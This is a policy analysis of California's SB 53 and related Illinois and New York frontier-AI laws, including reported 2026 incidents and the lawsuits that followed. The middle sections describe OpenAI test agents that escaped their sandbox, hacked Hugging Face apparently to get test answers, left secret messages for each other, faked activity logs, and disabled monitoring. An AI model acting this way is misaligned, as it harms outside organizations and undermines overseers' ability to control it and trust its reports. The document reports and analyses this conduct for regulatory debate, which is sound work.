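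How information is presented can also matter. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that adding San Francisco's hygiene scores to the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert for restaurants with serious violations reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent.

Common measures can also distort behavior. Ho and colleagues cite research that found public report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. If California published a simple safety score for AI models, developers might similarly focus on whatever raised it. Public graders can lower their standards too. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego's restaurant inspections and inconsistent scoring in New York.

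People who read disclosures under SB 53 also have less power to act on them. Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but avoiding an AI developer's products would not protect anyone from an epidemic that its model helped cause. California's attorney general cannot act against a developer simply because it has honestly reported a dangerous model. The legislature can respond to such a report with a stricter law, much as states used the figures on toxic releases, but passing one takes time.

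SB 53 is closer to the Toxics Release Inventory than to restaurant grading in how outsiders check disclosures. Government inspectors visited the restaurants, whereas factories reported their own emissions and quality checks covered samples of only about 50 plants. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A rise might only mean that factories were reporting more honestly. California would have the same difficulty interpreting developers' reports, because SB 53 requires no audits.

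The law is more likely to change conduct through the threat of stronger rules. In some cities in Los Angeles County, restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grades, and their scores improved almost as much as those of restaurants required to display them. Jin and Leslie thought the restaurants with a choice might have expected display to become compulsory. AI developers also have reason to expect stricter rules, because California officials have recommended them and New York's new office will have the power to issue regulations. That threat would largely disappear if Congress barred states from going beyond disclosure.

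### The problem of rare disasters

The comparison with other industries is weakest in measuring results. Ho and colleagues began their reanalysis to use hospitalizations to judge a randomized trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area. They found that even a 20 percent reduction would be hard to detect, because a few outbreaks caused most hospitalizations.

AI catastrophes, as SB 53 defines them, should be much rarer than food poisoning. If the law cut the chance of one from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the chance of going 20 years without one would rise from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked, even though halving the risk would be a major achievement.

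Researchers could also compare thousands of factories, water suppliers and restaurants, while SB 53 covers only a handful of developers. Those developers differ in many ways, and several must follow European rules at the same time. A water supplier that violates a standard one year can correct the problem before the next report, but a correction after an AI catastrophe would come too late.

To judge SB 53 sooner, California would need to count more common warning signs, such as stolen model weights, safeguards that fail and models that act outside their permissions. SB 53 usually doesn't require developers to report these events unless somebody is hurt.

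## What happened when SB 53 was first tested?

Two events in 2026 tested SB 53, and both involved OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group accused the company of releasing a model in breach of its own safety framework. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. The attack damaged that company but caused no known physical injury, so it was close to the threshold for what developers must report. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, under laws much older than SB 53.

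### A dispute over OpenAI's own wording

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level at which the company's framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI described the rating as a precaution. Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. If so, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

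OpenAI called the relevant wording of its framework "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). If a High rating was enough to require the extra safeguards, OpenAI had broken its own rule. But if the safeguards apply only to models that are both skilled at hacking and highly autonomous, OpenAI could accept the High rating and still deny that it owed the extra safeguards. The argument was therefore partly about autonomy, meaning how well a model can carry out long tasks without human direction. On that point, the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, according to Fortune.

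The Midas Project also argued, as a fallback, that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. This is a fair point, since OpenAI wrote the text and could have changed it at any time. SB 53 would have allowed a clarification as long as OpenAI published and justified it within 30 days. But OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity in its own favor, so clarifying the rule would not necessarily have made the release safer.

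SB 53 gives no rule for interpreting a company's framework, so a judge would have had little guidance. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it, but a framework is not a contract. OpenAI could have argued that the state should not fine a company under a rule whose meaning was uncertain. The state would also have needed a way to measure the model's autonomy, and the most obvious source would have been OpenAI's own tests.

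The law's ban on misleading statements would probably not have helped either. OpenAI had published the High rating and openly said it found the wording unclear, so it would have been hard to show that the company had deceived anyone about the safeguards.

The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No enforcement action over the release appears to have become public since. The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

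Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it, but the dispute suggests that even this modest duty is hard to enforce. Many frameworks set no clear threshold. OpenAI had one and treated its model as having reached it, yet people still disagreed about what the company then had to do. To be enforceable, a framework has to make clear both the threshold and what the company must do once a model reaches it.

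Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, a watchdog that caught a company ignoring its framework could only complain that the company had broken its word. Under the law, The Midas Project could allege a violation of state law, and a journalist could ask California's attorney general what he planned to do about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. The models were running as agents, meaning they could carry out long series of actions by themselves. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks for the test. The agents got out of the isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find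 the answers to the test.

On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion that it had detected and stopped. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for an August hearing, quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

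No human had directed the agents to attack the company. OpenAI later told legislators that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, plainly did not apply, because both require death or bodily injury and nobody was hurt. The attack looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the August hearing, declined to classify it. He said the term has technical and legal meanings that depend partly on whether people could contain the model. His answer would not have changed the duty to report.

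A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack involved one of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nothing suggests that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. It would apply if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, the test was not designed to provoke that deception, and the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

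In July, Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An agent that uses every available means to finish a task has not necessarily deceived anyone.

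Evidence that came out in late August makes deception much easier to show. METR, which investigated independently with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so falsifying them is about as clear an example of deception as the definition could cover.

Running a test probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting. KQED wrote that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena also thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion.

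The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argued that the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was therefore far from the disasters the law describes. They added that almost any improvement in a model's capabilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so a court would need a way to decide which increases are material.

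There is also a good argument that the attack did demonstrate a material increase in risk. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that no human had ordered, and they evaded their developer's control, which is another route to catastrophe under the law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It would be awkward for the company to say this publicly and then tell a judge that the attack demonstrated no such increase.

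The evidence available since late August makes a duty to report more plausible than the state has acknowledged, though not certain. A small change in the facts could also change whether an incident must be reported. After the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Its witness at the hearing, Kyla Guru, explained that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Those intrusions also reached companies that had nothing to do with the test, but they would not be reportable without some attempt to deceive Anthropic. Guru said that one of the models was not a frontier model, in which case SB 53's incident rules would probably not apply to it.

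### What the state did with the definition

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold, but he did not explain how he had applied the definition. His answer, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), refers back to remarks by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair. She had said that a loss of control is reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This was a mistake, because an actual injury to one person is enough. Neither of them mentioned deception in the exchange.

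The Assembly's background paper also omitted this category, describing reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials and legislators therefore seem to have discussed the attack without considering the one category that might have covered it.

Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR's findings came out. Since then the office has not publicly revised its conclusion.

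No report on the attack is publicly known. If OpenAI owed one, and the 15-day period began by its July 21 announcement, the report was due by August 5. On August 10, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and repeated that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. He had said earlier in the hearing that the state knew of the incidents through "voluntary public disclosure".

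The state would have learned little even from a report filed on time, because SB 53 requires only a short description and a few basic details. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know, including how OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents and whether it had secured the testing environment properly. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

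But voluntary accounts include only what the company agrees to disclose. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine the matters a regulator would most want to investigate: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were and how effectively it had responded.

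### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's reportable events included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. Neither had to involve deception or an injury. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so the dispute over risk would have remained.

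SB 1047's ban on dangerous models would not have prevented the attack, because the ban did not apply to training or evaluation. The bill's binding safety protocol and its yearly audits, which would have begun in January 2026, were more relevant. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the weaknesses in the testing environment, but SB 53 did not require anyone to look for them.

### California sues under older laws

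Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI disputes the criticism, and the claims below about its conduct are allegations the state must still prove.

IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims in the suit. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California law must affect a community or a considerable number of people.

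Neither of the state's two claims is brought under SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and the opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still, in principle, support the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under that statute if it violates another law.

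Some of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. But to win under SB 53, the state would have to connect the statements to catastrophic risk as the law defines it and show that the policies were part of the framework. The Unfair Competition Law does not require either step.

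The nuisance claim avoids SB 53's limits more completely, because the state does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI's conduct could therefore be unlawful even if the company had followed its framework. But the known intrusions affected a limited number of organizations, so the state has to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else is serious enough to count as a nuisance.

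### The penalties and the order

Bonta asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each of the 17,600 hacking actions, the figure would be $44 million. Counting every person whom OpenAI misled could produce a much larger sum.

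The state wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and restore money or property it gained through unfair competition, though money is probably not the main point of the suit. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but not for court orders like these, which may be enough to explain why Bonta turned to general law.

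If he wins, a judge could require one company to take the sort of precaution that the legislature left out of SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require such monitoring. The company has therefore already accepted part of the principle, though it objects to facing such demands alone.

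### More than 80 incidents

In the complaint, Bonta says that OpenAI recently told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In his public statement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

As IBTimes UK points out, the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported about itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and there is no public breakdown by severity. In the complaint, Bonta alleges several serious cases in which agents gained access to databases of widely used code, foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and, at administrator level, critical systems inside OpenAI.

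The state considers OpenAI's answers inadequate. Bonta alleges that the company responded to his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

One disclosure cited in the suit could also matter under SB 53. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary work, OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion for evaluations. Whether it was a reportable incident would depend on whether the agents had used deception and how much catastrophic risk their behavior revealed. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported it to the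 Office of Emergency Services.

### OpenAI's reply

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

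The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions. But the complaint could hurt OpenAI in court, because Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and a problem that every major laboratory had recognized would be easier to foresee. This may depend largely on when each company recognized the problem.

OpenAI's argument about the value of testing is better. Lindsay told legislators that the lesson of the attack was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing", because developers cannot build safeguards against abilities they have not measured. A court weighing the dangers of OpenAI's experiments against their social value would have to take this argument seriously. But it is not a response to the state's claim that OpenAI could have run the same tests more safely. As of early December 2026, no court appears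 to have ruled on either claim.

### Too narrow, or useful in another way?

There is a strong case that SB 53 is too narrow. Hugging Face discovered the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control after the attorney general began investigating and, as far as is known, not from a report to the office that is supposed to receive reports of serious incidents. Officials who overlooked the rule on deception may be partly at fault. But a reporting duty that depends on proving deception and estimating catastrophic risk is a poor way to find out what happened, because the state needs the report before it can judge either one.

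The suit depends heavily on OpenAI's own words. A more favorable reading of SB 53 is that it made OpenAI commit itself in public, and that the state could then use those statements against it under stronger general laws, which SB 53 deliberately left in place. However, the opening of the complaint relies on broad assurances about monitoring and secure testing, and does not identify any promise that SB 53 forced the company to publish. OpenAI also had a public safety framework years before the law took effect.

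The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the same attack, although Alabama had no frontier AI transparency law. The subpoena defined the intrusion using OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical timeline, neither of which SB 53 had required. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Investigators could evidently start from voluntary disclosures and their ordinary powers. SB 53 may still help California if the state uses OpenAI's framework at trial, but so far there is little sign that the law made the suit possible.

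Relying on voluntary reporting also gives companies a reason not to look for failures or disclose them. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than those that kept quiet. Four months later, OpenAI's own count of its failures became one of the main points against it. A developer that had never searched its logs would have had no count to report. Companies would have less to lose by being candid if every large developer had to look for such incidents and report them.

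## Have later state laws added to disclosure?

Illinois has added the most. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, so officials will depend less on what companies choose to disclose. California passed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. No state has revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models or its duty of reasonable care.

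### Illinois copies the template

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law uses the definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk from California's SB 53 almost word for word, and the frameworks it requires must cover the same ten topics. It takes the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the registration requirement and the higher fines for repeated violations from New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing the "same core regulatory template".

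AEI reached a similar conclusion when it compared the three laws in October, grouping them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mostly in how each state checks what companies tell it.

| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (final RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
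| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency may add reporting rules | No | Yes | No express power |
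| Dedicated whistleblower rules | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | No | No |

Illinois also copied the weakest part of SB 53, its definition of a critical safety incident. Under both laws, the theft of a dangerous model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured. If nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to officials, so the 72-hour deadline doesn't apply.

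### What the auditor has to check

The Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires companies to write, publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Section 10 also bans misleading statements and limits redactions. The audit does not cover the act's separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, except where the company makes promises on those subjects in its framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations generally, which is broader than the act's text.

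The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out.

An audit like this could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a watchdog accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The watchdog had only public documents. An Illinois auditor would be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework, and would have to give a signed opinion on whether the company had complied. But the opinion might come months after the model's release, and the auditor would still have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant.

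Vague frameworks are a harder problem. The audit that California legislators removed from SB 53 would have identified passages too unclear for anyone to judge compliance, but Illinois does not require its auditors to do this. A company that promised only "appropriate" tests and spent an afternoon on each model would probably still pass the Illinois audit. The assessment of internal controls might reveal how few people did the work, which the public would not learn under SB 53, but the auditor would not have to say whether an afternoon was enough.

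Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, acknowledged this limit when Pritzker signed it. He told Capitol News Illinois, in a report carried by the Springfield Business Journal, that the audit checks whether a company is complying with its safety framework, and that a company could do everything it promised and still have a risky model. He would like outside evaluators to judge how risky a model is and whether it is ready for release.

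### Who may audit, and who sees the result

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But no state body approves the choice, and the developer can hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

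The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Those exist for company accounts, but frontier AI auditors have much less to draw on. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected in committee that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The objection is reasonable for judgments about internal controls, but weaker for the simpler question of whether a company ran a test it had promised to run.

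Developers may restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, for example by making them read it on company premises or forbidding them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act gives officials no express right to the full report, although the developer must keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

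Officials in other states can read the published version too. OpenAI has released a single framework designed to satisfy California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but does not require audits. If an Illinois auditor reported that OpenAI had broken its framework, California's attorney general would have a lead for a case under SB 53. Illinois's law may therefore make California's easier to enforce.

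The act also protects the audit by limiting when developers can meet a designated federal standard instead of the state's requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that the federal standard must also require independent audits. California and New York don't set this condition in their own provisions on federal substitutes.

### California prepares auditors but does not require audits

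Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies now must.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how "independent verification organizations" can apply for official status, what qualifies them and how they can lose it. These are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one of these organizations as a condition of operating in the state.

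The bill was once more ambitious and more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that it originally would have had private organizations certify AI models under the attorney general's supervision. If a certified model hurt somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The certifiers resembled the licensed private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed, but the bill added the legal presumption to reward developers for taking part.

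Legislators replaced that plan with a state commission. A California State Assembly committee analysis, on file by early July 2026, describes a commission that would have published minimum standards for checking legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety. The final version drops the commission, and the state will set criteria for the organizations instead of safety standards for the models. The final version also treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, which is roughly how courts would treat one anyway.

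Dropping the presumption helped victims, because a careless certifier could have shielded a careless developer. But it also removed developers' main reason to volunteer for verification. A company might still want an official verifier's approval to reassure customers or insurers, but that incentive is weakest for companies with the most to hide.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with California law without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main rules:

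- auditors may not check their own work or have an interest that would compromise their independence;
- they may not assign a person who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months;
- their reports must disclose what they could not assess and any gaps in the access they received;
- a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

These independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois, but legislators weakened one of them. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply to the developer days later. The law also requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public or the state.

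Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said after the signing that the state "cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". California still lets frontier developers assess themselves, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. The new laws would matter much more if the legislature added that requirement, since the auditors and the rules for them would already exist. Wiener predicted in February that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

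### Two years later than SB 1047

Three texts have set a date for yearly audits of frontier developers.

| Text | Audits from | What the auditor checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 2026 | All the developer's main duties, including reasonable care | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 2030 | Whether the developer followed its own protocol, and which passages were too vague to tell | Audit removed before passage |
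| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | The framework, transparency reports and related duties | Enacted in 2026 |

State audits will start two years later than they would have under SB 1047. The delay matters because SB 1047's auditors would have started work in 2026, the year OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing and its agents attacked Hugging Face. Those auditors would also have had a broader task, because a company could have followed its protocol and still failed to take reasonable care.

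Illinois requires developers to retain an auditor every year starting in 2028, two years earlier than the SB 53 draft proposed. California legislators had chosen 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, whereas Illinois gives companies and auditors about 18 months from the signing. The Illinois act sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so the public may not see the first report until late 2028 or even 2029.

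Developers will also probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much help from California. Its criteria for verification organizations are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and its register of auditors opens a year later. SB 1047 would have avoided some of this problem by having the Government Operations Agency, which must now write California's voluntary criteria, issue binding rules for audits.

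### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2026), lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to accept other commitments in place of its own rules. In the passage that Transformer quoted, a developer would count as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as enacted allows only a federal substitute, and only for incident reporting.

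By April 2026 OpenAI had become more open to state laws, provided they were consistent with one another. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, including its audit provisions.

In August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted monitoring during training and evaluation. Engadget reported that it also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

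A monitoring duty would fill a gap in SB 53, but the one OpenAI proposed covers only conduct that threatens a third party's security and confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would miss a model that copied its own weights to a rented server or disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, unless the model also threatened a third party's data. In the published passages, OpenAI asked for monitoring, which is of limited use to the state unless developers must also report what they find.

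An expert told Fortune that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors, and show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously. The suspicion about competitors is plausible, but how much the rule would hurt them depends on which developers it covers. If it applied only to large frontier developers, it would spare small startups and mostly affect OpenAI's richest rivals, which can afford monitoring. A rule for every frontier developer would burden smaller laboratories more.

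The recommendations from Newsom's review of California's AI safety laws go further than OpenAI's request, but those reported so far do not include audits.

### A pacing agreement, and bills in other states

On September 4, Wiener, Bores and Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the House, asked the leading AI companies to agree on how fast they develop more powerful models. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the agreement should pace development "until safety research catches up". The companies would jointly negotiate this Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, and independent third parties would verify it. The three lawmakers wrote in a letter quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) that the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

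The proposal addresses a problem that none of the country's three frontier AI laws covers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared that less careful competitors would carry on, and a joint agreement would reduce that fear. But the laws' sponsors were asking companies to accept the most important restraint voluntarily, as governments had done at Seoul in 2024. Independent verification would improve on Seoul, though companies would still have to agree to it and could presumably withdraw. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

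Lawmakers elsewhere have had less success. In Michigan, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The New Republic reported at the end of that year that similar bills were moving through the legislatures of Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois. CSIS counts all three as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, but in its October comparison AEI lists only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws. Utah's bill had already died after the White House opposed it. Lightner's sponsorship and the Illinois vote show that the idea appeals to some Republicans. The Illinois House vote was unanimous, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted no.

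### Why the laws grew

One explanation is that the first laws made the later ones possible. The Illinois text strongly supports this, since it shares language with the laws that had already passed. An earlier bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), proposed a public computing service called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. A tested template saves legislators work and makes it harder for companies to complain about conflicting state rules. But it does not explain the audits, which neither California nor New York had enacted. Illinois took that idea from bills that had failed or been cut back. Didech had already included audits of large developers in another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, and legislators in California and New York had drafted audit provisions before dropping them.

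The incidents of summer 2026 cannot have prompted the Illinois law. The legislature passed it on May 29, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and Pritzker signed it three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack. Its supporters pointed to earlier warnings. Didech mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release.

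California's AB 1405 fits that explanation much better. FastDemocracy records that a Senate committee shelved the bill on August 29, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025) still listed that date on July 28, 2026. The bill became law six weeks later. The attack also came before OpenAI's request to amend SB 53, the sponsors' letter on pacing and Newsom's review. SB 813 is evidence against that explanation, because it was already advancing before the attack and the version that passed in August was weaker than the one pending in early July. The incidents seem to have given California's legislators a reason to act quickly, but not to have made them willing to impose an audit.

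The remaining explanation is that companies now prefer state rules they helped to shape. With no federal law, three matching state laws are the closest thing to the single national rule OpenAI has wanted since 2024. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a company that complies there has little reason to behave differently elsewhere. This explains why the largest developers supported SB 315 and probably why it passed so easily. But the industry was divided over the audits, and a company that cared only about uniformity would have preferred a copy of SB 53 without them.

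The shared template best explains what the Illinois law contains, and company support best explains the lack of resistance to it. That support has a limit, which no state has tested since 2025. Both an audit against a framework and OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule let the developer decide what is safe enough. New York's legislature last tried to take that decision away from developers with the release ban in the original RAISE Act. Technology lobbyists pressed for a text closer to SB 53, and the governor removed the ban.

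## Could federal law replace the state laws or cap them?

Congress could do either. California, New York and Illinois can enforce and build on their frontier AI laws only as long as federal law allows it. Since 2025 the Trump administration and members of Congress have tried several times to stop them, but no attempt had displaced a frontier AI law by early December 2026. The leading House bill would replace much of the three states' laws with mostly stricter duties. Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it so that tougher state laws would survive.

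### Who can override a state law

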